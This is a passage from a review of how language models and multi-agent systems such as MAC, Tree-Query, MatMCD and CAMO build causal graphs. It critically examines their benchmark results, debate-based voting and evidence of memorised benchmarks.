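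*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes a similar but more careful argument. It describes the training objective as symmetric and suggests that capturing the asymmetry between cause and effect may require a different one. But a model trained on a symmetric objective can still learn from sentences whose meaning is asymmetric. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position for time series, treating transformers as learners of causal structure. The inputs in a time series follow the order of events, which is a great help that prose does not offer.

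### How well do models read a causal story?

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case with their experiments, which show that models from 2022 to 2024 were easily misled by the way a text was written. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, on sentences that stated a cause either explicitly ("because", "as a result") or more loosely ("contribute to", "pave the way for"). They wrote each sentence with the cause first and with the effect first. The models did better with explicit wording. Some did significantly worse when the effect came first, especially when the wording was loose. The models also had different biases, with GPT-4o tending to identify causes and Falcon-40B tending not to.

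Next they added irrelevant material. Extra text before or after the causal statement did little harm, extra text at both ends did somewhat more, and extra text between the cause and the effect did the most. As they increased the gap, up to 150 words or ten extra entities, the models missed more true causes and reported more false ones, which tended to be things mentioned close by. In their illustration, a paragraph opens with a heavy snowfall and ends with a traffic jam, with road crews, rerouted buses and careful pedestrians in between. A model is likely to name the pedestrians as the cause of the jam instead of the snowfall.

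Yamin and colleagues ran a more controlled version of the test. They had models write roughly 2,500 short narratives from known causal chains. Human readers given a sample of 100 recovered the right chain 98% of the time. GPT-4o answered questions about cause and effect well when the events appeared in causal order and much worse when they appeared in reverse. Asking it to reason step by step did not fix this.

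They also wrote stories that contradict common belief. In one, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, lack of sleep makes a woman unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness sharpens her mind. A model that follows the story should answer yes when asked whether the job led to her cheerfulness. For a more realistic test, they used chains from CauseNet and separated the pairs that agreed with the model's beliefs from those that did not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

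| Text and pairs | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read off an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, agrees with belief | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model-written, conflicts with belief | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Web sentences, agrees with belief | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Web sentences, conflicts with belief | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the model first writes out the causal graph of the whole story, and a program then derives the answer from that graph. This nearly removes the problem, so the model could identify the causal relations in the story. When asked directly about one pair, it often answered from what it had learned in training instead.

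This weakens the main advantage of working from documents, which is that the reader knows where each arrow came from. Someone could give a model the report of the 2002 hormone trial, ask about hormones and the heart, and get the answer that was accepted in 1995, before the trial. Newer models may do this less often, but a user who asks only about that pair of variables can't tell when it happens. Extracting the whole graph first works better, as long as the model then answers from the graph without seeing the story again. When Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o both its extracted graph and a story told in reverse, the improvement disappeared.

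## How do teams of agents build causal graphs, and what do they report?

A single model that answers a question about Mek and Erk with one letter makes the whole decision itself, but in a team of agents it is harder to tell where the decision is made. Several copies of a model may propose, criticise and vote, with a statistical algorithm, a search engine or a simulator used between these steps. The agents have titles such as Judge, Arbiter or Expert, but these matter less than which step makes the final decision about each arrow in the graph and what information that step uses.

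### MAC: two debates with an algorithm between them

*Multi-Agent Causal Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Le, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes MAC, a system that the survey *Causal MAS* (2025) calls pioneering. MAC works in four steps.

1. Choose an algorithm by debate. An agent called the Affirmative sees the variable names, some background on the dataset and a few rows of data, and picks one of three to five statistical algorithms. The Negative sees that choice and argues for a different one. The Judge decides between them.
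2. Run the algorithm. Another agent writes code to run it on the full dataset, and fixes the code if it fails.
3. Put the graph into words. The algorithm returns a grid of zeros and ones, which a language model reads poorly, so MAC turns it into statements such as "Hot → Sales" and "Hot → Swim".
4. Debate the graph. The Affirmative proposes a complete causal graph, the Negative proposes a rival, and the Judge picks one of the two as the final answer.

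In Le and colleagues' example of the first debate, the dataset has 20 temperature variables. The Affirmative recommends GES because it suits continuous data. The Negative objects that temperatures often have unmeasured common causes, which GES assumes do not exist, and recommends FCI. The Judge chooses FCI unless the background information gives good reason to rule out such causes. The debate is sensible and addresses the right assumptions.

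In the second debate, the prompts tell the agents to remove links and find colliders as the PC algorithm does, then to direct the remaining links by plausibility. But nobody tests independence at this stage, and the agents no longer see any rows of data, so they judge from the variables' names which ones would be independent. In the worked example, an agent assumes that smoking and a gene are independent causes of lung cancer, then states this as its conclusion. The measurements can influence the final graph only through the list of arrows from step 3, and the debaters can drop any of those, so a language model decides every arrow in MAC.

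For each difference between the two graphs, the Judge gives a point to whichever side fits the background information better. The graph with more points is adopted whole, so if the Affirmative wins three disputes and loses two, the final graph still contains its version of the two it lost. If the scores are level, the Negative's graph wins. Le and colleagues describe the Negative as offering a plausible alternative rather than differing for its own sake, but in the prompt they print, they tell it to make its links differ from the Affirmative's "as much as possible". So when the Affirmative is mostly right, a tie selects a graph that the Negative made deliberately different.

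### What MAC scores

Le and colleagues tested MAC on five small datasets. Child, Cancer and Earthquake come from the collection described earlier. Survey has six variables about people's education, work and travel, and Auto has five measurements for each of 392 cars, such as weight, horsepower and fuel economy. They compared MAC with five statistical methods (PC, FCI, GES, LiNGAM and an exhaustive search for the best-scoring graph) and four that use a language model: a single plain prompt, ReAct (a prompt that alternates reasoning with actions) and two hybrids that combine a model's judgments with statistical search.

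MAC came first in ten of 15 comparisons (three measures on each of five datasets) when it ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in nine with DeepSeek-R1 and in seven with GPT-4o.

| Dataset | Best statistical method | Algorithm chosen by debate | Single prompt | Second debate alone | Full MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0.36 (PC) | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Auto | 0.57 (GES) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
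| Earthquake | 1.00 (exhaustive search) | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 0.62 (GES) | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Survey | 0.65 (LiNGAM) | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The first debate did badly. The first column is a demanding standard, because an analyst couldn't have known in advance which statistical method would do best on each dataset. But an analyst who ran GES every time would have scored 0.20, 0.57, 0.00, 0.62 and 0.54, at least as good as the method chosen by debate on all five datasets.

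Le and colleagues highlight the perfect reconstruction of Earthquake, the burglar-alarm network. On that dataset, the algorithm chosen by debate found no correct arrows. The second debate, which used the variable names without any graph from data, scored 0.93 with Gemini and 1.00 with GPT-4o. The correct arrows therefore came from the story that the names suggest. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have seen these well-known networks in training.

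Still, the data seem to help. Across the five datasets and three models, adding the first graph to the second debate raised F1 in 12 of 15 cases, sometimes by a lot, as on Auto with DeepSeek-R1, where it rose from 0.24 to 0.56. Even a graph with many wrong arrows may show the debaters which variables are related, leaving them to fix the directions.

The margins call for caution for two reasons. On Child, MAC with Gemini averaged a structural Hamming distance of 24.33, barely better than the 25 for an empty graph, although MAC with DeepSeek-R1 reached 15.67. Also, Le and colleagues say that they ran every method ten times, but each distance is a whole number, so an average of 24.33 is possible with three runs but not with ten.

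### Other systems in which a language model decides

*Bayesian Network Structure Learning through Large Language Models* (Cai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses no data. Like the method of Vashishtha and colleagues, it takes the variables in groups of three. An agent called the Decider proposes the arrows within a group, a Critic checks the proposal, and an Arbiter decides if they disagree. Each possible arrow gets a confidence score equal to the share of groups in which it appeared. The model then removes arrows that an indirect route already explains, and a program breaks any remaining loop by deleting the arrow with the lowest score.

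On Cancer, with five variables, the system reproduced the reference exactly. On Alarm, with 37, its F1 was 0.25, while a single plain prompt scored 0.24. On Hailfinder, a weather-forecasting network with 56 variables, the system scored 0.14 and the plain prompt 0.11. Alarm has 7,770 groups of three variables and Hailfinder has 27,720, so these gains of 0.01 and 0.03 took a very large number of questions. The graphs also had far too many arrows. On Alarm, the system's distance from the reference was about 93, while an empty graph's would have been 46.

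On Hailfinder, the plain prompt had a much lower distance than the team, 103 against 245. Cai and colleagues call this misleading because the plain prompt left about 22 variables with no arrows, while their system connected all of them and had no loops. Those properties make a graph easier to use but no more likely to be true. Users can also see that an unconnected variable is missing something more easily than they can spot a false arrow.

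*Step-by-Step Causality* (Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes Tree-Query, a system that also works without data but replaces open discussion with a fixed sequence of questions about each pair of variables.

1. Is there a backdoor path between them? This is a route that enters the supposed cause through an arrowhead, such as diet ← health awareness → weight. A confounder creates one.
2. Are the two variables independent?
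3. Does a hidden common cause explain the relation?
4. Which one causes the other?

The system asks questions 2 to 4 twice, once assuming that a backdoor path exists and is blocked, and once assuming that there is none. A fixed rule turns the answers into one of four verdicts: independent, hidden common cause, or an arrow in one direction or the other. The order lets a reader see where a verdict came from. The weakness is that the rule can return only one verdict, even though real variables can share a hidden cause and also affect one another. When the system is confident of a hidden cause, the rule skips the matching answer about direction.

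A panel of "experts" answers each question by majority vote. One expert thinks about interventions, another about independence, another about paths, and so on, but they are prompts for the same underlying model. The system then tests how firmly the panel holds its view. It repeats the question several times, and has three hostile characters, named Contrarian, Deceiver and Hater, argue for the opposite answer. If p is the share of answers on the majority side at first, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares still on that side after each hostile argument, then

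confidence = (2p − 1) × (1 − average of |pⱼ − p| / p)

Suppose nine answers in ten are "yes", and after the three arguments the shares are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The first factor is 0.8, the second is about 0.78, and the confidence is 0.62. This measures how stable an answer is, which matters because an answer that changes under a bad argument deserves little trust. But a stable answer may still be wrong. A model trained only on the medical literature of 1995 would probably have kept answering that hormone therapy was beneficial after all three characters had argued against it.

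Ding and colleagues tested Tree-Query with four small models on a set of reference graphs. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average structural Hamming distance was 31.4 using Tree-Query and 52.3 when asking the model one direct question per pair of variables. The reductions with the other three models were also about 21.

Ding and colleagues also present a case study on diet and weight. Given only those two variable names, Tree-Query reported a confidence of 0.98 that diet affects weight and 0.67 that a hidden cause confounds the relation. The second figure fell to 0.24 when they added exercise to the list, and to 0.03 when the list included both exercise and basal metabolic rate. They conclude that adjusting for these two variables removes the remaining confounding. But they had no measurements of diet, weight or exercise, so they could not have adjusted for anything. The drop shows only that the model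 became less confident that the list left out something important. This could help someone planning a study decide what to measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend the system as a source of hypotheses to combine with data.

### Systems that send the decision back to an algorithm

Other systems use agents to gather knowledge but leave a statistical algorithm to draw the graph. *Exploring Multi-Modal Data with Tool-Augmented LLM Agents for Precise Causal Discovery* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents MatMCD, which first runs the PC algorithm on the data. A search agent then looks up the variables on the web, or in a computer system's event logs, until it judges that it has enough information. It summarizes what it found about the variables and their relations. A second agent goes through PC's graph and explains why each arrow or missing arrow does or doesn't make sense, and a further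 prompt turns each explanation into a yes or no. The system then reruns PC with these answers as constraints.

The last step guarantees a graph without loops. The data can affect the result, but how much is less clear, because the agent gives a verdict on every possible arrow and the algorithms follow those verdicts "to varying extents", according to Shen and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues report that MatMCD reduces errors by up to 66.7% compared with the best earlier method. That figure is from the car data, where the number of wrong arrows fell from three to one in a graph of five variables. On the Sachs protein data, F1 was 0.42, slightly below the 0.44 of PC alone, but the distance from the reference fell from 24 to 17 because MatMCD proposed fewer false arrows. On Child, F1 rose from PC's 0.34 to 0.50, and to 0.54 in a variant that asks the model for two guesses with confidence levels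 and keeps the one with the higher confidence.

Shen and colleagues' most practical test used two cloud computing systems, each with well over a hundred components, in which engineers had traced a failure to its source. They had no reference graph, so they used each method's graph to rank the components by how likely they were to have caused the failure. PC ranked the actual sources 5th and 13th. MatMCD, which could read the components' logs, ranked them 2nd and 7th. The paper's claim of an 83.3% improvement over the best competitor rests on these two cases. The sample is small, but the test measures something an engineer would care about, and the logs provided evidence about those particular systems that a model could not have learned from its training text.

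*OrcheCause Agent* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, OrcheCause, that takes documents from the user as well as data. A language model extracts statements of cause and effect from the documents and passes them to the discovery algorithm as hard constraints, which the algorithm must obey. Statements from public databases become soft constraints, which the data can outweigh. A coordinating agent works out which analyses a request needs. If someone asks for the root cause of a problem, the agent plans a causal graph first, then equations for each variable, then the diagnosis.

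| Sachs data | Arrows proposed | Correct, out of 19 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC, default settings | 12 | 5 | 0.32 |
| PC, tuned settings | 16 | 6 | 0.34 |
| Plus statements from a document | 17 | 11 | 0.61 |
| Plus a pathway database | 13 | 11 | 0.69 |

The counts follow from the precision and recall that Yang and colleagues report, which imply a reference graph with 19 arrows, two more than bnlearn's version. The document nearly doubled the number of correct arrows, and the database removed four wrong ones without adding any. But the document was the original paper on this dataset, which is about the network the system had to find. The test shows that OrcheCause can carry arrows from a relevant paper into a graph, but not how it would do with documents that lack the answer or are wrong. If a document were wrong, a hard constraint would prevent the data from correcting the mistake. On Alarm,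 where PC alone scored 0.93, the added knowledge raised the score by about 0.01.

In Causal-Copilot, the system of Wang and colleagues, an algorithm and a language model share the decisions about arrows. The language model may overrule the algorithm only on arrows of moderate confidence, so it has the most influence where the data are least conclusive. The agent also chooses the algorithm and its settings, handles data collected over time, and writes recommendations for the user. Wang and colleagues report that it outperforms existing baselines. At the far end of this range, Zheng and colleagues have built causal-learn+, a platform whose agents help with everything except deciding the arrows.

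An early model for these combinations was the Causal Modelling Agent, described by Abdulaal, Hadjivasiliou and colleagues (2024) in *Causal Modelling Agents*. A language model first proposes a graph from the variable names, and a program uses that graph to fit a neural-network version of a structural causal model to the data. The program returns the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. The language model then writes a note for its own use on what changed and whether the fit improved, and suggests amendments, first to the graph as a whole and then to one pair of variables at a time. The cycle then repeats. Abdulaal and colleagues tested the agent on graphs of Arctic sea ice, a wine grape and Alzheimer's disease, and drew up the Alzheimer's graph with five medical specialists. They report that the agent can outperform methods that use only data or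 only names.

Data can catch some of the language model's mistakes in this loop. In a simulated example, age affects two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease, amyloid and tau, and amyloid also affects tau. The correct graph had an average log-likelihood of about 4,403, compared with about 3,858 for a graph missing one of the arrows. But as Abdulaal and colleagues note, the fit distinguishes graphs only up to Markov equivalence. With all three variables linked, a flexible enough model would fit just as well with the arrow running from tau to amyloid. In this system, the direction of that arrow therefore depends on the language model, however much data there are.

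These methods all have difficulty with hundreds of variables, because most of them rely on questions about pairs or groups of variables. One response is to divide the variables into clusters, have agents study each cluster using documents and independence tests, and let a human expert correct the resulting graphs while combining them. The expert then makes the final decision on some arrows, and readers can ask the expert for reasons and references.

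### Causes inside a simulated society

Unlike the other systems, CAMO (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) can intervene. It looks for the causes of collective outcomes, such as political polarisation, in simulations where many language-model agents play people who talk, trade or work. Five other agents, outside the simulation, do the research.

1. The Worldview Parser collects documents on the topic and extracts possible causes. Where the documents disagree, it keeps the competing explanations.
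2. The Worldview Integrator merges these and defines each cause as something a program can calculate from the simulation's logs, such as a ratio or a running average.
3. The Causal Cartographer keeps a factor if it makes the outcome more predictable by some minimum amount, drops those that become redundant, and runs a discovery algorithm on the rest. This typically leaves some links without a direction.
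4. The Simulation Scriptwright designs an experiment for the most important of those links.
5. The Counterfactual Adjudicator runs the simulation in pairs, with the suspected cause set to two different values and the other random events held the same. If the outcome consistently differs, the arrow becomes a fixed part of the graph.

If the experiments contradict the working explanation, the agents revise or abandon it and begin again. The graph they produce covers only part of the society. It contains the smallest set of factors that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. It also includes the paths to those factors from the agents' behaviour and the simulation's settings.

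Yu and colleagues used statistics from the Chinese company Meituan to build a simulated food-delivery platform whose causal structure they knew. With DeepSeek-V3.2, CAMO recovered all the true arrows and added one false one, for an F1 of 0.96. On the same simulation, the best hybrid of a model and an algorithm scored 0.85, MAC 0.71, and PC 0.26. The competitors had only names or logs, so the comparison doesn't show that CAMO reasons better from the same evidence. With a smaller DeepSeek model, CAMO scored 0.74.

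Yu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, this time using GPT-5 mini. The complete system produced a graph 5 arrows away from the reference. The distance rose to 10 without the experiments and to 23 without the first two agents, which turn documents into hypotheses. Experiments can only test hypotheses that have been proposed, and in this system those came from text.

An arrow that holds up in a paired run of this kind has better support than any other arrow in this section, because someone changed the cause and watched the effect. But it describes cause and effect inside a program. In the delivery simulation, CAMO rediscovered a structure that the researchers had built in. Yu and colleagues studied polarisation and the spread of inflammatory messages in AgentSociety, a larger simulation whose "people" are language models acting on prompts. If an experiment there showed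 that agents who see more hostile posts become more extreme, the result could reflect how people behave, how people in the training text behave, or only how a particular model responds to a particular prompt. The experiment could not separate these possibilities, because none of its participants is a person. Yu and colleagues limit their claims to the simulator and warn that the results may not transfer beyond it. The results may still be enough for someone who wants to improve the simulator or predict how a group of AI agents will behave.

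The systems compare as follows.

| System | Inputs | Agents' roles | What decides an arrow | Test data | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | Data, names, background | Two debaters, judge, coder | The judge's choice between two graphs | Five datasets, 5–20 variables | First in 10 of 15 comparisons |
| Decider–Critic–Arbiter | Names and descriptions | Proposer, critic, arbiter | The agents' rulings, then a rule to break loops | Cancer, Alarm, Hailfinder | F1 of 1.00, 0.25 and 0.14 |
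| Tree-Query | Names | Panel of experts, three hostile characters | Majority votes and a fixed rule | Reference graphs without data | About 21 fewer wrong arrows than one direct question per pair |
| MatMCD | Data, names, web pages or logs | Searcher, constraint-setter | PC, under the agents' constraints | Five datasets, two cloud systems | Up to 66.7% fewer errors |
| OrcheCause | Data, documents, databases | Planner, analyst, knowledge extractor | An algorithm, which must obey the documents | Alarm, Sachs | F1 on Sachs from 0.32 to 0.69 |
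| Causal-Copilot | Tables or time series | One agent for the whole analysis | Resampling, with a model ruling on doubtful arrows | Tables and time series | Better than existing baselines |
| Causal Modelling Agent | Data (including images), names | Proposer and critic | A model's amendments, guided by fit to data | Sea ice, wine, Alzheimer's disease | Can outperform data or names alone |
| CAMO | Simulation logs, documents, the simulator | Five research roles | Tests on logs, then experiments in the simulator | Four simulated outcomes | F1 of 0.96 on simulated deliveries |

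### What can a debate add?

The usual case for using several agents is that a group makes fewer mistakes than its members. Suppose that three judges each have a 70% chance of being right about the direction of an arrow, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the majority is right about 78% of the time. With five such judges the figure is 84%, and with 11 it is 92%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

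This calculation depends mainly on the assumption that the agents err independently. Three copies of one model were trained on the same text and will often make the same mistake. If each copy is right 70% of the time and they always agree, voting leaves accuracy at 70%. Suppose instead that they all give the same answer on 80% of questions and err independently on the other 20%, with each copy right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. A majority vote of three copies is then right about 72% of the time. An unlimited number of copies would reach only 76%, because voting can only help on the 20% of questions where they err independently.

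Ding and colleagues prove a guarantee for Tree-Query that depends on the same condition. If each of m experts has an error rate α below one half, and the experts err independently, then the chance of a correct verdict after M questions is at least

1 − M × exp(−2m(0.5 − α)²)

With four questions and experts who are right 70% of the time, this formula requires 55 experts per question to guarantee 95%. With three experts it gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Ding and colleagues argue that once the pair of variables is fixed, the remaining errors come from each expert's internal workings and are therefore independent. But the experts share a model, so they share most of those workings too. Prompting one copy to think about interventions and another to think about paths may vary their answers a little, but both copies still have the same training.

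In a debate, unlike a vote, agents can respond to each other's reasons. This can help when a mistake is easier to recognise than to avoid. If one agent lists cancer as an effect of a positive X-ray, another may point out that the tumour came first. An agent can also share new evidence, such as a log file or a test result. In the hormone example, neither exchanging reasons nor sharing evidence would have helped much before the trials, because all the agents would have known the same observational studies.

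A fair test of whether debate helps would give a single model the same budget as the team. Le and colleagues come closest to this with a version of MAC that has one agent in place of the Affirmative, the Negative and the Judge. The F1 scores below are averages over their five datasets and three models.

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Single plain prompt | 0.59 |
| MAC with one agent | 0.52 |
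| Second debate alone, without a graph from data | 0.63 |
| Full MAC | 0.72 |

Full MAC scores far higher than the one-agent version, and Le and colleagues conclude that debate is essential for larger or more ambiguous graphs. But the one-agent version costs about half as much, and it is a weak baseline. On Child, Auto and Survey, where debate seems to help most, it scored below the single plain prompt with all three models. Perhaps a lone agent relies too heavily on the poor first graph, and debate mainly prevents that. On the two smallest networks, Earthquake and Cancer, one agent running on GPT-4o reproduced the reference perfectly, while the full team did not.

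Comparing the first and third rows is in some ways more informative, because neither version uses a graph derived from data. Here the debate added 0.04, scoring higher than the plain prompt in nine of the 15 cases, lower in four and the same in two. Le and colleagues also extended the debate from one round to as many as five, but this didn't help. The scores mostly fluctuated, and on Survey and Auto they got worse.

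MAC uses 16 to 25 times as many tokens (word fragments, the units providers bill by) as the standard baselines. Up to half of them go to writing and debugging code. For the price of one MAC run, a researcher could ask the model the plain question at least 16 times and keep the arrows that appear in most of the answers. Le and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much of MAC's advantage comes from the agents' arguing and how much from repetition.

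The comparisons for the other systems have the same gap. Ding and colleagues compare Tree-Query with one direct question per pair. Taken literally, their published procedure with three experts and five repetitions needs 78 model calls per question and uses seven questions per pair, for a total of 546 calls per pair, compared with one for the direct question. Cai and colleagues compare thousands of three-way discussions with simple prompts.

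Shen and colleagues also tested a single model that revises PC's graph in one pass. On Child it scored 0.54, as good as the best version of their team. On the Sachs proteins it reduced PC's F1 from 0.44 to 0.05, whereas the team kept it at 0.42. The team's score on Sachs fell to 0.20 without the separate step in which an agent explains its reasons before answering, and to 0.22 when only one search was allowed. The extra agents helped on that dataset, but mostly by preventing a language model from spoiling a graph that the algorithm had already found.

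## Do high benchmark scores show discovery or recall?

MAC's perfect score on Earthquake and GPT-4's 97% on the Tübingen pairs both came from public benchmarks, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* that when Kıcıman and his colleagues showed GPT-4 part of the Tübingen data table, it could fill in 61% of the rest.

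A model can recall a benchmark's answers in two ways. It may have memorised the graph itself, in which case its score is no evidence of how it would do on other graphs. Or it may have learned from thousands of documents that, for example, smoking causes lung cancer, in which case its score is some evidence of how it would do on other well-studied questions. Neither is discovery, if discovery means finding a causal relation that nobody has yet written down.

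### Completing a graph from its name

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces three tests of whether a model has memorised a dataset's causal graph. In each test, the model receives the dataset's name and part of its graph, and must fill in the rest.

1. Give some of the variables and ask for the others.
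2. Give all the variables and some of the arrows, and ask for the remaining arrows.
3. Give some of the variables with the arrows between them, and ask for all the other variables and arrows.

The share given ranged from zero to three quarters. Srivastava and colleagues ran their main experiments on a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021. The table shows this model's F1 scores when the share was zero and the model had only the dataset's name or, in the second test, the name and the variables.

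| Graph | Variables, arrows | Variables, from the name | Arrows, from the name and variables | Arrows, from the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8, 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Cancer | 5, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 5, 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Child | 20, 25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 27, 52 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 37, 46 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Four newer graphs | 11 to 63, 10 to 138 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

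The columns where GPT-4 had only a network's name are better evidence of memorisation than the perfect scores in the fourth column, which Srivastava and colleagues stress. GPT-4 listed all 37 variables in the Alarm network, which nobody could work out from the word "Alarm". It also produced every arrow of Cancer and Earthquake from their names. The perfect scores are weaker evidence because anyone with a little medical knowledge who saw the five variables in Cancer would draw an arrow from smoking to cancer and another from cancer to the X-ray.

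On the larger networks, GPT-4 could often list the variables but not the arrows. It listed all 20 variables in the Child network but recovered fewer than half of the arrows, even when the prompt included the variables. So a model may be unable to reproduce a benchmark even if the benchmark was in its training text.

The tests also give erratic results. GPT-4's score for naming the variables in the Child graph fell from 1.00 to 0.11 when the prompt included a quarter of them. On the Alarm graph, its score for naming the missing arrows fell from 0.49 to 0.00 when the prompt included three quarters of the arrows. More help should not make a memorised graph harder to complete, so a low score on these tests is weak evidence that a model has not seen the graph.

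### Four newer graphs

Srivastava and colleagues then collected four graphs published after 2021. One is Abdulaal and colleagues' Alzheimer's graph, which links characteristics such as age, sex and education to measurements from brain scans. To build it, five specialists each drew a graph, and the final version kept every arrow that at least two of them had included.

Two more graphs come from a project on COVID-19. Seven to 12 medical experts built the smaller one over several sessions and workshops, and other experts checked it. It follows the disease from the virus's entry into the body, through its effects on the lungs, to the symptoms. The larger one, made in a similar way, adds complications in the heart, liver, kidneys and blood vessels.

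The fourth graph, about delays on Swedish city buses, is incomplete. The experts listed only ten arrows that must exist, such as one from the time a bus spends at a stop to its delay on arrival, and ten that cannot.

When the prompt listed all the variables, GPT-4 scored 0.00 at finding the remaining arrows of all four graphs, however many arrows the prompt already included. On the third test it sometimes did a little better, reaching 0.34 on the Alzheimer's graph when the prompt included a quarter of the variables and the arrows between them. The same model reached an F1 of 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph with the breadth-first questions of Jiralerspong and colleagues, so the zeros don't prove that it knew nothing about these graphs. Even random guessing should beat zero, since thirteen arrows chosen at random among the 11 Alzheimer's variables would include about two of the 19 correct ones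 on average. Perhaps GPT-4 often gave no usable answer when asked to complete a named dataset that it didn't recognise.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, all the variables of a graph and asked for all the arrows at once. It scored 0.55 on both the Alzheimer's graph and the smaller COVID-19 graph. The zeros therefore suggest that GPT-4 had not memorised these graphs, but they don't measure how much it knew about the subjects.

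Srivastava and colleagues obtained these F1 scores with two methods that use only a language model:

| Graph | Variables, arrows | One question per pair | Breadth-first questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, lungs | 11, 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Alzheimer's | 11, 19 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Swedish buses | 11, 10 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| COVID-19, complications | 63, 138 | Not run | 0.05 |

Breadth-first questions scored 0.93 on Asia but about 0.55 on the Alzheimer's graph, which is of similar size. Srivastava and colleagues present this drop as a sign that results on the old benchmarks are too flattering. That is probably right, but memorisation can't explain the whole drop, because small, simple graphs are also easier to draw. The Alzheimer's graph has only three more variables than Asia but more than twice as many arrows. Breadth-first questions also scored only 0.46 on Child, another old public network.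 In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the single request scored 0.32 on Child and 0.35 on Insurance, lower than on the two newer graphs.

With breadth-first questions, GPT-4 had higher precision than recall on the Alzheimer's and COVID-19 graphs. It proposed 13 arrows for the Alzheimer's graph and ten for the smaller COVID-19 graph, and nine were correct in each case. But it missed more than half of the arrows in each reference graph. On the graph of complications, it found only five or six of the 138 arrows.

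The score for the buses is harder to interpret. Asking about every pair produced 25 arrows, and five of them were on the experts' list of required arrows. The precision of 0.20 comes from counting the other 20 as mistakes, but the experts had ruled out only ten arrows. They had therefore given no opinion on at least ten of those 20.

### Do newer models recognise the old benchmarks?

Srivastava and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1 on the four graphs, and GPT-4-Turbo scored about as well as GPT-4. All three models were out of date by late 2026. Tests of newer models have been narrower than the original set, and the results depend heavily on the model and the benchmark.

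*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports a test of whether GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, could list the arrows of five networks from the networks' names. Its answer for Asia was almost perfect, leaving out only a variable that combines two of the others. For another network, it listed 15 arrows, the correct number, but only two were right. For Alarm, it returned an empty list, even after being prompted to do its best.

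Larger models may recall more. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports an audit of how many variable names open models could recall from a seven-variable graph. All five larger models, with 31 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), recalled at least six names, while five of the seven smaller models recalled three or fewer. On a 15-variable graph, the larger models with available figures recalled about half the names.

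Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, used a similar test to choose their benchmarks. They gave the model each dataset's name and the title of its paper, then asked for the number and names of the variables. As a result, they reported the Sachs proteins, the subject of the CausalAgent demonstration, separately from their main results. They acknowledge that the test cannot rule out indirect exposure to the causal relations. GPT-4's results on Child also show that how well a model knows the variable names can differ from how well it knows the arrows between them.

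Some researchers have therefore changed how they use the old networks. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* still includes scores on them for comparison with earlier work, but does not use those scores as the main evidence that its method generalises. On several of these networks, a language model working alone found most of the true arrows but added many false ones.

### Later training data and renamed variables

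A graph can test for memorisation only if the model's training data ended before the graph appeared. Each new model has later training data, so any given graph eventually stops working as a test. Srivastava and colleagues made the four graphs easier to find by collecting them in one paper, which prints the bus experts' required and forbidden arrows as text. They argue that a few copies among so much training data are unlikely to be memorised, but still recommend drawing new graphs from each year's research.

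Lyu and colleagues describe the Alzheimer's and COVID-19 graphs as newer than GPT-4o-mini's training data. But the smaller COVID-19 graph had appeared online in February 2022, before the October 2023 cutoff that OpenAI gives for that data.

Even a correct date rules out only recall of the graph itself, because a new graph can consist entirely of old facts. Doctors knew long before 2022 that damaged lungs lower the oxygen in the blood, so a model can draw this arrow in a COVID-19 graph it has never seen without discovering anything. A test of discovery would need a reference graph with relations that researchers established only after the training data ended, preferably including some that surprised them. The hormone trials would have been a good test for a model trained on text up to 1995.

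Another approach is to disguise the variables. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced meaningful names in causal-reasoning questions with placeholders. Nine leading models from 2024 to 2026 lost 29.6 percentage points on the CRASS question set and 18.0 on e-CARE. The loss almost vanished in part of a third set, where the original names were already invented words. This suggests that the models had been relying on what the names mean, and that the placeholders themselves did little harm.

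However, this doesn't show that the models had memorised the questions. CRASS and e-CARE are about everyday events, and a person would also struggle to say what causes what if the events were called A and B. Removing the names stops a model from using legitimate knowledge as well as any memory of the benchmark. The questions then test reasoning from the stated premises, which is a different skill from knowing about the world.

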